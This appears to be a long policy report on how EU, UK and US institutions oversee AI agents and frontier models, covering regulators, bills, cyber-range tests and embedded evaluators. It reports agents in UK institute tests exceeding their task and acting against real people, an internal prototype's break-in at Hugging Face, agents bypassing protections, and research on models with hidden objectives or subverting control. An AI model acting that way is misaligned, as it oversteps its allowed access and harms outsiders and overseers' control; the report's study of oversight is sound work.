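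The Commission also relies on outside experts. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent specialists advises the Office and can alert it to systemic risks, and the Office has invited bids for technical help, including evaluating the safety and security of AI agents, according to the European Commission. This is a reasonable way around rigid pay scales, since people who would never take a job in Brussels may agree to advise or work on contract. But the panel first met only shortly before enforcement began, and part-time advisers cannot follow a company week by week. The Office's own staff still have to decide which tests to commission and whether to believe the results.

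Its third argument is that introducing the Act in stages lets officials learn from the first rules before they apply the next. This argument has some merit for agents, because legislators wrote most of the Act before agents were in wide use. *Dispatch from Brussels* (Maiziere, 2026) notes that the Commission acknowledged in its August 2026 guidance that "AI agent" has no legal definition. Enforcing Article 14 now, without standards, might have produced a lot of paperwork but little oversight. The Code of Practice is already closer to what agents require, because it calls for companies to test models with the tools and surrounding software that turn them into agents.

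Companies have deployed agents without waiting for the lessons, however, and the high-risk duties will not begin for another year. The delay is worthwhile only if the Commission uses it to fill the new posts and write clear rules for agents. The posts should be available before December 2027, but the amendments that postponed the high-risk duties also gave the Office new work, including supervising agents such as Codex.

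Voss has already complained that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like. Uuk reports that in November a group of think tanks, politicians and researchers urged EU leaders to back the Office's full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also asked for the ability to check what companies declare about their computing power and test results. The Office has had the legal right to demand much of that information since August, but someone with the right expertise still has to check it.

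## Britain's AI Security Institute and its existing regulators

Britain has no general AI law. Its AI Security Institute can test frontier models but cannot give orders to the companies that build them. Older regulators can, but under laws about other subjects, such as privacy and payments. In 2026 the institute and the regulators both worked on AI agents, while most of the EU's high-risk rules had yet to take effect.

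### A test institute without legal powers

Ministers announced a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023, turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in early 2025. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute has evaluated frontier models since November 2023, about seven months after ministers announced the taskforce. The EU took more than five years to get from a proposal to enforceable rules. But a government can set up a research body without passing a law, and the institute has no power to demand a model, delay a release or order a recall.

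The institute has advantages over the AI Office in pay, hiring and computing access, and companies have also cooperated well with it. In April 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview while the AI Office was struggling to get access to it. In November the institute tested an unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with the hacking safeguards switched off, which it could hardly have done without OpenAI's help.

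Companies have good reason to cooperate, since they get expert testing from a body that cannot fine them. But a company that expects an embarrassing result can refuse.

### How long the hardest test lasted

The AI Security Institute measures models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small and weakly defended company. The institute then built harder ranges, and on December 1 it published the results from the hardest one in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

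Earlier ranges contained a weak path that the designers had planted for the model to find. Zero Energy has none, and its designers followed many of the practices that security experts recommend. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency, reviewed the design. Two of the three OpenAI models broke in every time they finished a run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these figures:

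| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Without human help, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its ranges before.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, but its true success rate could be lower than 100%. A model that succeeded 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of a perfect score (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05). A lower rate would hardly matter in practice, because an attacker who fails can try again for another $168.

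The test was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the model a head start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly cautions that customers cannot simply point the public version at a real company and expect it to get in. But the result makes the safeguards more important, because users could draw on this ability if the safeguards failed.

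The Zero Energy range took five months to design, build and secure, and the models solved it the first time the institute used it. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The institute can still use the range to compare models by time and cost, but not to find out how much harder a network they could defeat.

In April the AI Security Institute said that it planned to build test ranges with active monitoring, detection software on individual machines and live incident response. If the next range also takes five months and a stronger model arrives sooner, the institute may again learn only that the model can pass its hardest test, not how much more it can do.

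The institute also had little time to influence the release. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, OpenAI released the model within days, and the results came out two weeks later. The institute said the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical", a threshold on the company's own scale of hacking ability. If the institute had found a danger that OpenAI denied, it could have warned ministers and the public but could not have stopped the launch. The NCSC did use the findings to tell organisations to reassess their defences, a benefit that required no power over OpenAI.

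### The institute's own runaway agents

An overseer that tests dangerous agents also has to contain them. In early August, about two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, the institute reported a similar failure. In a small number of runs of one of its hacking tests, agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. The institute had given them internet access because a real attacker would have it. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the agents ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

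The AI Security Institute paused its riskiest hacking tests and restarted most of its evaluation work around October 1. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how several of its teams, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered the design of the tests and their environments.

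So even a specialist government body had been running its most dangerous tests without adequate live monitoring, much as OpenAI had. The repairs were necessary, but they took about two months, during which the institute could not run the tests most relevant to a new hacking model. Staff rebuilding the test environment could not build new tests either. The institute published what had gone wrong, although no AI law required it to. It also had to answer questions from the data protection regulator, which has legal powers.

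### Four regulators and the same product

That regulator is the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). It works with three others through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF): the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Ofcom, which regulates communications and online safety. The forum is voluntary, and its members enforce their own laws separately.

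On March 9 the CMA published guidance for businesses that use agents, according to Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026). On March 31 all four DRCF regulators published *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a discussion paper that does not set policy. They agreed that existing law applies to agents and that a firm remains responsible for complying with it, however much its agent does alone.

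The regulators wrote that most agents then in use needed close supervision and took only a few steps, for instance to submit an expense claim. That description was soon out of date, because the tasks people gave Codex were quickly getting longer that spring.

The regulators were more perceptive about where existing law might struggle. An agent can compare offers, accept a contract and pay almost at once, before its user has followed any of it. Pricing agents may learn to keep prices high without being told to, which competition law is poorly suited to address because it mostly covers agreements or coordination between companies. A network of agents can also cause harm even when each agent appears harmless. The regulators' discussion paper made non-binding suggestions to map such systems and set clear thresholds for when an agent must ask a person.

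On October 8 the ICO announced that it had asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments of agents. It was concerned about cases in which agents had bypassed protections or reached external systems such as Hugging Face's. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that an agent's autonomy was "not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). The ICO also opened a six-week call for evidence.

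Such work can take years. The same announcement reports that, after two years of scrutiny, ten large developers, including Amazon, Google and DeepSeek, had changed how they handle personal data or promised to. An eleventh, xAI, was under formal investigation over its chatbot Grok. Getting these commitments is a considerable achievement for a regulator working under a general privacy law. But two years is longer than many agents have existed, and the ICO still has to check that the companies keep their promises.

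On October 30 the four regulators addressed personal agents, which act for individual consumers. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) sets out how existing law applies to these products and how the regulators will work together as more people use them. On November 16 the regulators wrote to the Chancellor and other ministers that some firms had contacted them early, but that engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators" (DRCF, 2026, quoted in Loosemore, *Latest Agentic Score*, 2026).

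That complaint exposes a weakness in the British approach. A company that needs no financial licence can generally launch a consumer agent without permission from any of the four regulators. If it talks to them late, they can warn it about the product but have little chance to change the design.

Eight days after the letter, Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in Britain. *UK Regulators Put Meta's Muse on Notice on Launch Day* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the ICO, CMA and FCA all published statements the same day. The ICO's chief executive said the office had told Meta before the launch that users must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data.

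The FCA also published its expectations for agents that day, in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). They cover technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. A technology company could have to follow financial rules if its agent arranges loans, helps make payments or makes investment decisions for consumers, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). This is probably the most important of the year's clarifications, because companies that have never dealt with a financial regulator can learn from it that they may have to.

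### A pair of boots

Suppose Priya tells a shopping agent to buy her walking boots for no more than £120. The agent searches her email for her shoe size, finds a hospital letter about her diabetes, and sends the whole letter to a shop along with her address. It found the shop through a post on a social network and chose it over two cheaper ones because the shop pays the agent's maker a commission, which nobody has mentioned to Priya. The agent misreads the price and pays £1,200, and the shop turns out to be fake.

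Each regulator could act on a different part of this:

| What went wrong | Regulator | What it could examine | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent shared a hospital letter | ICO | Whether the maker limited the agent to the data it needed and kept the data secure | Which company is responsible, if several handled the letter |
| The agent paid £1,200 to a fake shop | FCA | How the bank or payment firm behaved, and the maker too if its service counts as financial | Whether the maker needs a licence |
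| The agent favoured a shop that paid commission | CMA | Whether the maker misled Priya | How much the maker had to tell her, and when |
| A social network carried the fake shop's post | Ofcom | Whether the network met its online safety duties | Whether the agent itself falls under Ofcom's rules |

Every visible harm in the table has a regulator with the power to investigate and impose fines, which is encouraging. But the law firm Ashurst, discussing a similar case in which a payment agent uses personal data to commit fraud, concludes that the result would depend on how well the regulators coordinate. If each opens its own case, the maker may have to explain the same two minutes of activity four times, and one regulator may hold the log that another needs.

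None of these investigations automatically gets Priya her money back. Her claim will probably depend on whether she authorised the payment. She authorised an agent to spend up to £120 on boots, but a bank that sees only a valid payment instruction may not know about that limit.

The larger gap is in oversight of the model inside the agent. Suppose the model misreads prices in the same way in 50 other products. The FCA might see some bad payments and the CMA some complaints, but neither has the general job of testing the model, and nobody has to approve it before sale. The AI Security Institute could test it if the developer agreed, but it has concentrated on dangers to national security and public safety, which don't include overpriced purchases.

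Britain also has no general duty to report AI incidents. The maker would probably have to tell the ICO about the leaked letter, because data protection law requires firms to report risky leaks within 72 hours. If the agent had overpaid without leaking anything, that duty would not apply. An authority looking for a fault shared by many agents would have to infer it from complaints and from reports that companies made for other purposes.

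### Regulators with agents of their own

Regulators may be able to monitor more activity by using AI themselves. The FCA has an especially strong reason to try. It regulates the conduct of about 35,500 firms and is preparing to supervise about 60,000 more businesses for money laundering, according to PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026). Even with some overlap between the two groups, the number of firms it oversees could more than double, and its staff is unlikely to grow at that rate.

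In June the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said it was exploring agents as a "first responder" in monitoring wholesale markets. The agents would work through a billion rows of data a day, alongside human judgement, to help find market abuse sooner. The FCA also plans to use generative AI to speed up authorisations and sort the information firms send it.

This supply of data is an advantage because the FCA can see trading as it happens, whereas the AI Office mostly learns about models from documents and occasional tests. But so much data also produces many false alarms. If the software flagged one row in a million, staff would get 1,000 alerts a day. Reviewing them at 15 minutes each would take 250 hours, or the full working day of about 33 people. The FCA would need software that groups related alerts and correctly dismisses most of them, and it would still have to check a sample of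 the dismissed alerts to find out what the software was missing.

The other members are also experimenting with AI. In March the four regulators wrote that regulators were testing "monitoring agents" to check whether firms comply with the rules. In June the DRCF (2026) published lessons from its members' use of generative AI, covering governance, staff skills and finding harmful designs on websites, according to SCL's *DRCF shares insights about innovating with generative AI* (2026).

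These are plans and experiments, without figures for how many violations the tools catch, how many they miss or how much staff time they save, so it is too early to count them as added oversight capacity. The FCA could provide better evidence by running an agent on old market data in which its investigators have already confirmed abuse, then publishing how much of it the agent found and how many false alarms it raised.

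### Whether Britain needs an AI act

The government has so far preferred to work through existing regulators. In a joint letter, *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation*, the technology and business departments (DSIT and DBT) asked 19 regulators to publish plans for supporting safe AI innovation and to report on their progress every year. The letter focuses on sectors where ministers think AI has the most potential, such as life sciences, finance and law, so economic growth is a large part of its case.

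There is also a good oversight case for relying on existing regulators. Existing law already applies, so the ICO could question companies about agents in October without waiting for Parliament to define an agent. A financial regulator already knows what a suspicious payment looks like, which a new AI regulator would have to learn. Parliament also avoids the risk Collingridge identified of fixing rules in statute while the technology is changing quickly.

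The case for relying on existing regulators is weaker where no sector regulator is responsible. It also depends on 19 regulators each finding people who understand agents, when even the AI Office and the AI Security Institute compete for the same specialists.

On December 1, ten organisations and experts, including Privacy International and Big Brother Watch, asked the prime minister for an AI bill. The Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) sets out five demands:

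1. Binding duties for everyone involved in an AI system, from development to use.
2. A ban on AI technologies that are incompatible with human rights.
3. An independent regulator with enough powers, staff and money to hold companies to account.
4. Ratification of the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights.
5. No exemptions that would weaken people's protection.

The groups noted that Parliament's human rights committee had published recommendations two months earlier, and that the government's reply, due on November 14, had not appeared. The groups' main evidence concerns discrimination and decisions about housing, welfare and asylum, rather than agents. Still, binding duties on developers and a regulator to enforce them would fill much of the gap in Priya's case. A ban on certain technologies would do less, because her agent's job was ordinary and the problem was how the agent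 did it.

A bill this broad could take years to pass and put into practice. For agents, a shorter law might achieve more in the near term. It could give the AI Security Institute a right to test frontier models before release and require developers to report serious incidents to a body that shares the lessons with regulators and other companies. The main risk is that companies would cooperate less with the institute. They may share unreleased models with the safeguards off partly because the institute does not regulate them. If its findings could lead to a fine, their lawyers might limit its access to the legal minimum. Parliament could reduce that risk by giving the institute the right of access and leaving penalties to another body.

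Departments that run public services could decide now, without new law, which tasks an AI agent may do on a citizen's behalf, how it must identify itself and how people can get its mistakes corrected. Tom Loosemore, who writes about digital government, said in November that he knew of nobody senior in government who had published a position on agents that use public services for citizens. If Priya's agent had filled in a benefits claim instead of buying boots, an error could have cost her months of income.

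## American state laws and the bills before Congress

The United States has no federal regulator for frontier AI. A small federal centre tests models with their developers' consent, and a few state laws require companies to publish and report information. Several bills in Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, but if one passes, officials will still have to build it before it can oversee anything.

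### A test centre without a law behind it

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the closest American counterpart to Britain's AI Security Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's standards agency, and was called the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. No statute establishes it, so a commerce secretary could reshape or close it without asking Congress. It also cannot require developers to hand over models for testing. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily signed its first testing agreements in August 2024.

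Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the centre for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If one specialist costs $300,000 a year including overheads, the full $10 million would pay for about 33 people, with nothing left for computing. METR and the AI safety unit in Brussels are about that size. This estimate is rough, since the centre may be able to borrow staff from elsewhere in government.

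On June 25 the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill to put the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on technical experts. The bill would give the commerce secretary 60 days after enactment to establish the centre (House Science Committee, 2026). The centre would receive the authorised money only if Congress appropriated it separately.

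The centre has also lost Chris Fall and Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post from the summer that cites their recent departures, the centre is unlikely to function particularly well in the near future.

Federal officials nonetheless have more influence over releases than this budget suggests. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's steps since Anthropic announced Mythos in April amount to a de facto licensing system, although President Trump expressly denied creating one in his June 2 order. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. An informal system can start quickly, but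 companies cannot be sure what it requires, outsiders cannot check how officials apply it, and the next administration can drop it.

### Who enforces the state laws

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and review it every year. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer must publish a report on the model's capabilities, intended uses and risk assessment results. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, while the attorney general handles civil penalties. In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will start receiving reports in January, and the attorney general will be able to sue developers. Neither state's law requires developers to get approval before releasing a model.

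Neither state appears to have published how many people work on its law, but the choice of agency gives some idea of the expertise available. California's Office of Emergency Services mostly coordinates the response to wildfires, earthquakes and similar disasters, which is poor preparation for judging whether a model deceived its developer. New York's financial regulator already examines the cybersecurity of banks and insurers, so it may adapt more easily. The 2025 expert report that California's governor commissioned before SB 53 passed recorded doubts about the state's capacity to oversee frontier AI, and nothing made public since has resolved them. In the one known test of California's law, the state ruled that the Hugging Face break-in fell below the reporting threshold. That ruling depended on the statute's wording, so it reveals little about the office's technical skill.

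A state attorney general who has no permanent team of AI specialists can still investigate a company after a serious failure by hiring experts for that case. Hiring experts case by case is much less suitable for reading every framework and transparency report to find the one that leaves out a danger.

### What the federal bills would create

Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in Congress in September. But Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 that had cleared committee had reached the House floor by mid-September.

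Hashim and colleagues regard three proposals as serious attempts to regulate frontier AI. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has revised the FRONTIER Act, which she and Obernolte introduced in July. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, has introduced the MONITOR Act. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, which Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. The draft is the only one of the three with support from both parties, since Maloy is a Republican and Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act.

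| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | New office in the Commerce Department | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Commerce Department, working through CAISI |
| Approval before release | No | Yes | Government tests first, and the secretary can block release |
| Who examines the model | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
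| Main power to stop a model | Emergency order | Refusal of approval | Blocked release or emergency order |

The AI Kill Switch Act deals more narrowly with the ability to shut models down, so it would complement a regulator rather than replace one.

#### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would leave a regulator much to decide. It covers catastrophic risk from models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines this as the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Most harm from ordinary agents would fall outside this definition. Even a fault that cost two million shoppers $900 each, or $1.8 billion in total, would fall outside it unless a regulator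 counted all those purchases as one incident.

The largest developers would have to hire a licensed private verifier to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $50 billion and had a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model would pass on a simple reading of the test, although many people would refuse to run that risk. The verifier would also have to estimate the expected benefits and the expected damage, and no accepted method exists for either.

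The bill's emergency power is more concrete. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary finding and gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
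2. A provisional order takes effect and lasts up to 45 days.
3. A full written finding can support a final order for 90 days, which the secretary can renew only with a fresh finding.
4. The developer can ask for a fast hearing, where the secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court.

A company that disobeyed would face a penalty of up to $10 million a day. These are strong powers with sensible limits, but the secretary would depend on evidence from companies, verifiers and incident reports. The July text handles incident reports well. Its reportable incidents include "loss of control" of a model, even if no one was hurt (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). OpenAI's break-in would probably have qualified, although it did not in California. The 72-hour deadline would begin once a company had reasonable grounds to believe an incident had occurred, so a company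 would gain less time by analyzing the incident slowly.

#### Limits on how fast AI improves

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. The draft would let CAISI require a company to set and respect limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the resources it puts into building them. CAISI could also require a minimum level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues interpret as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Most of the institutions in earlier sections try to add oversight capacity, but these provisions could also slow the growth in demand for oversight. In the hypothetical company's figures, slowing that growth made a bigger long-run difference than adding capacity.

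The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people or organisations. If it had applied in July, Hugging Face might have had a claim against OpenAI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a different proposal with a similar liability rule and concludes that lawmakers would still have to turn the principle into a standard that courts can use. Liability leaves some of the enforcement to victims and their lawyers, so enforcement depends less on how many officials the government can hire.

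#### Models that never go on sale

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, argues that rules must cover models used only inside companies. The July break-ins support this, because an internal OpenAI prototype was mainly responsible for one of them. The SAFE AI Act would have evaluators test models before both internal use and release. The July FRONTIER text also covers internal use, and would have large developers send the regulator a summary of the risks every three months unless they agreed on another schedule. The MONITOR Act centers on approval before release, which on its own does less to address internal use, since a company could keep a dangerous model for its own research.

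#### Who would pay

Under the July FRONTIER text, developers pay their own auditors and verifiers, plus a registration fee that covers only the cost of the register. The text creates the new office in one line of its definitions, without authorising a budget or special hiring powers. The June draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have given CAISI $100 million a year for three years and let it pay technical experts above the normal government scale. A revised bill could easily restore such terms. Without them, the regulator would be an official with many duties and few staff.

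The SAFE AI Act gives more of the work to the government. Placing six evaluators in each of five companies would take 30 people, which on the estimate above is nearly everyone CAISI's 2026 appropriation could pay for. That would leave the centre with almost nobody to write standards, read reports or advise the secretary on an emergency order.

### From a bill to a working regulator

The SAFE AI Act is a useful example for working out a timetable because it is the most ambitious of the bills and has at least one Republican sponsor. It would give the commerce secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If it has not passed when a new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

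| Step | Fast case | Slow case | Where the date comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors introduce the bill in the new Congress | January 2027 | January 2027 | Congressional calendar |
| The president signs it and emergency powers begin | July 2027 | July 2028 | Assumption |
| The regulator's head takes office | October 2027 | January 2029 | Assumption: three or six months |
| The first 30 evaluators are in post | April 2028 | October 2029 | Assumption: six or nine more months |
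| Most duties begin | January 2029 | January 2030 | The draft's 18 months |
| The detailed rules are settled | January 2029 | July 2032 | Assumption: on time, or four years after signing |

The slow case for the rules has a precedent in a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, which still lacked a settled definition after four years, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. In the fast case, Congress would have to pass a major technology law within six months, and the president would have to sign it. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive and Trump as still opposed to regulation. Neither case is a forecast, because the new Congress may be more willing to act and another serious incident could change minds quickly.

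OpenAI's recent pace gives a rough estimate of how many models will be released in the meantime. Its flagship in July was GPT-5.6 Sol, and by mid-November it had released GPT-6 Astra and then GPT-6.2 Astra, about one new flagship every two and a quarter months. At that rate it would release eight more during the 18 months between signing and the start of most duties, and 11 between now and January 2029. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier companies. If the other four released flagships half as often as OpenAI, the total would be 24 over the 18 months and 33 by January 2029. A few months of one company's releases are weak evidence for a two-year rate, and some new versions change little. But even half the estimate would mean about a dozen new flagships over the 18 months.

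Emergency powers would cover some of this gap. The secretary could halt a model from the first day, but in the fast case the evaluators would not arrive for another nine months. Until then, the evidence for a halt would have to come from CAISI's voluntary tests, whistleblowers or the companies.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would give the new office 180 days to write three sets of rules. If public comment took 60 days and revisions took 30, the office would have 90 days to appoint its head, hire staff and draft the rules, which seems unrealistic. The largest developers would have to hire a verifier within a year of the office licensing the first suitable one. If the office met its deadline and issued that licence three months later, compulsory verification would begin about 21 months after enactment, later than most of the duties in the SAFE AI Act.

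Congress could shorten the wait without weakening the rules by funding the regulator and starting to hire before the main duties are ready. The House Science Committee's bill on CAISI could do this even if lawmakers spent another year debating the rest. The bill has support from both parties and places few requirements on companies. If it provided $100 million a year instead of $20 million, it would probably bring real oversight sooner than would a tighter deadline for an office that does not exist yet.

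### The objections

Some critics doubt that the government knows enough to regulate frontier AI, and California's expert report shows that even people sympathetic to regulation share some of this doubt. Britain's institute is the best reply, because it shows that a government can recruit people able to test the leading models, but CAISI's budget makes that hard to repeat. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with only about five companies to examine, a government team could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors. It also points out that pre-release tests restrain companies only as far as CAISI has the capacity to run them. An understaffed regulator might approve models it has barely examined, or delay harmless ones until a tester is free.

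The burden on small firms is a weaker objection to these bills than to AI regulation in general. The July FRONTIER text requires audits and published safety frameworks only from developers with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years. Only developers with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending would need verifiers. A start-up that earned $20 million and spent $300 million training a frontier model would still have to publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents. A company that builds an agent on somebody else's model would normally have no duties. The June draft excluded every developer with revenue of $50 million or less, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Dropping that exemption was sensible, because a developer's low revenue does not make its model less dangerous. A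 more troubling gap is that the regulator could raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it, so a dangerous model that needed less computing power would not be covered.

Companies would rather follow one national rule than 50 state ones, and the earlier federal drafts gave them much of what they wanted. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged it harmful overall because it would override so many state AI laws. The narrower July version would have stopped states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on frontier developers, but left states free to regulate how people use AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* welcomed that compromise.

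By December, none of the three main bills overrode stronger state laws. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act call it "a floor – not a ceiling" in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Developers will have to send similar reports to several governments, which wastes some effort. But there is a practical reason to accept this for now. If Congress displaced state duties as soon as it passed a law, California could lose an enforceable rule a year or more before the federal replacement took effect. Lawmakers who want a single rule could delay any override until the federal regulator has staff and has issued its standards.

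Industry capture is harder to prevent. The largest companies have the most expertise, and they help to write the laws. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill to lawmakers in the autumn. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. A coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and Consumer Reports told Senate leaders in September that the government, not companies, must set binding standards, and that audits must be compulsory and independent.

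Government standards would reduce one kind of capture, in which companies are judged only against promises they wrote themselves. They would do less about the shortage of experts. An evaluator who spends two years inside a frontier company may hope for a job there at several times the salary, and may hesitate to block its next release. Paying evaluators more and making them wait before joining a company they had examined would help, though a long wait would also make them harder to recruit.

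## Private evaluators, by invitation or under licence

The FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act would both rely on private verifiers to examine frontier models. Neither is law, but private evaluators already work inside Anthropic and OpenAI at the companies' invitation. These "embedded evaluators" come from outside the company but have access close to an employee's. An invitation can take effect within weeks, while a licensing law takes years, but the company can withdraw its invitation.

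### Why evaluators want to be inside

Until recently, outsiders usually tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that much of the risk depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model and how staff respond to an alert. Outsiders cannot assess these procedures by testing the model alone.

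*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that gives some support to the case for deeper access. The researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams had access to the model's internals and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth had only the access a customer would have, and failed. One failed team is weak evidence, but the result fits Apollo's argument.

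### The White House accord and the first invitations

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators continuing, employee-like access. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Free Press Journal's *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* lists the accord's four layers as controls on the models, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards.

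Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", which is fair, since the pact has no penalties. The accord did extend the idea of outside evaluation to companies that had not offered it, including Google and Meta. But Anthropic summarises the pledge as partnering with "independent external auditors or evaluators", and a company could do that while showing its evaluator very little. The pledge's effect therefore depends on the agreement each company makes with its evaluators.

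#### Anthropic's terms

Under an arrangement it announced on October 15, Anthropic gave six METR staff company equipment, desks and the use of internal tools. Their access is nearly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions. METR may disclose that Anthropic has required them, and whether the findings depend heavily on the redacted material.

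Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that publishing some of the company's safety information would help malicious users or competitors. Anthropic instead shows that information to evaluators and lets them publish their reasoned conclusions. It also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, which have less access and more limited rights to publish. It was in early talks with Hugging Face, the victim of OpenAI's July break-in.

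#### OpenAI's terms

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a narrower job than METR has at Anthropic. Two of the evaluators describe some of the conditions in their own announcements, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz (2026) collects most of the other conditions in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

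| Evaluator | What it examines | Announced scale | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | A first phase, with a second assessment agreed provisionally | The first phase covers only that run |
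| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | Six weeks from early December | It cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Continuing collaboration | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

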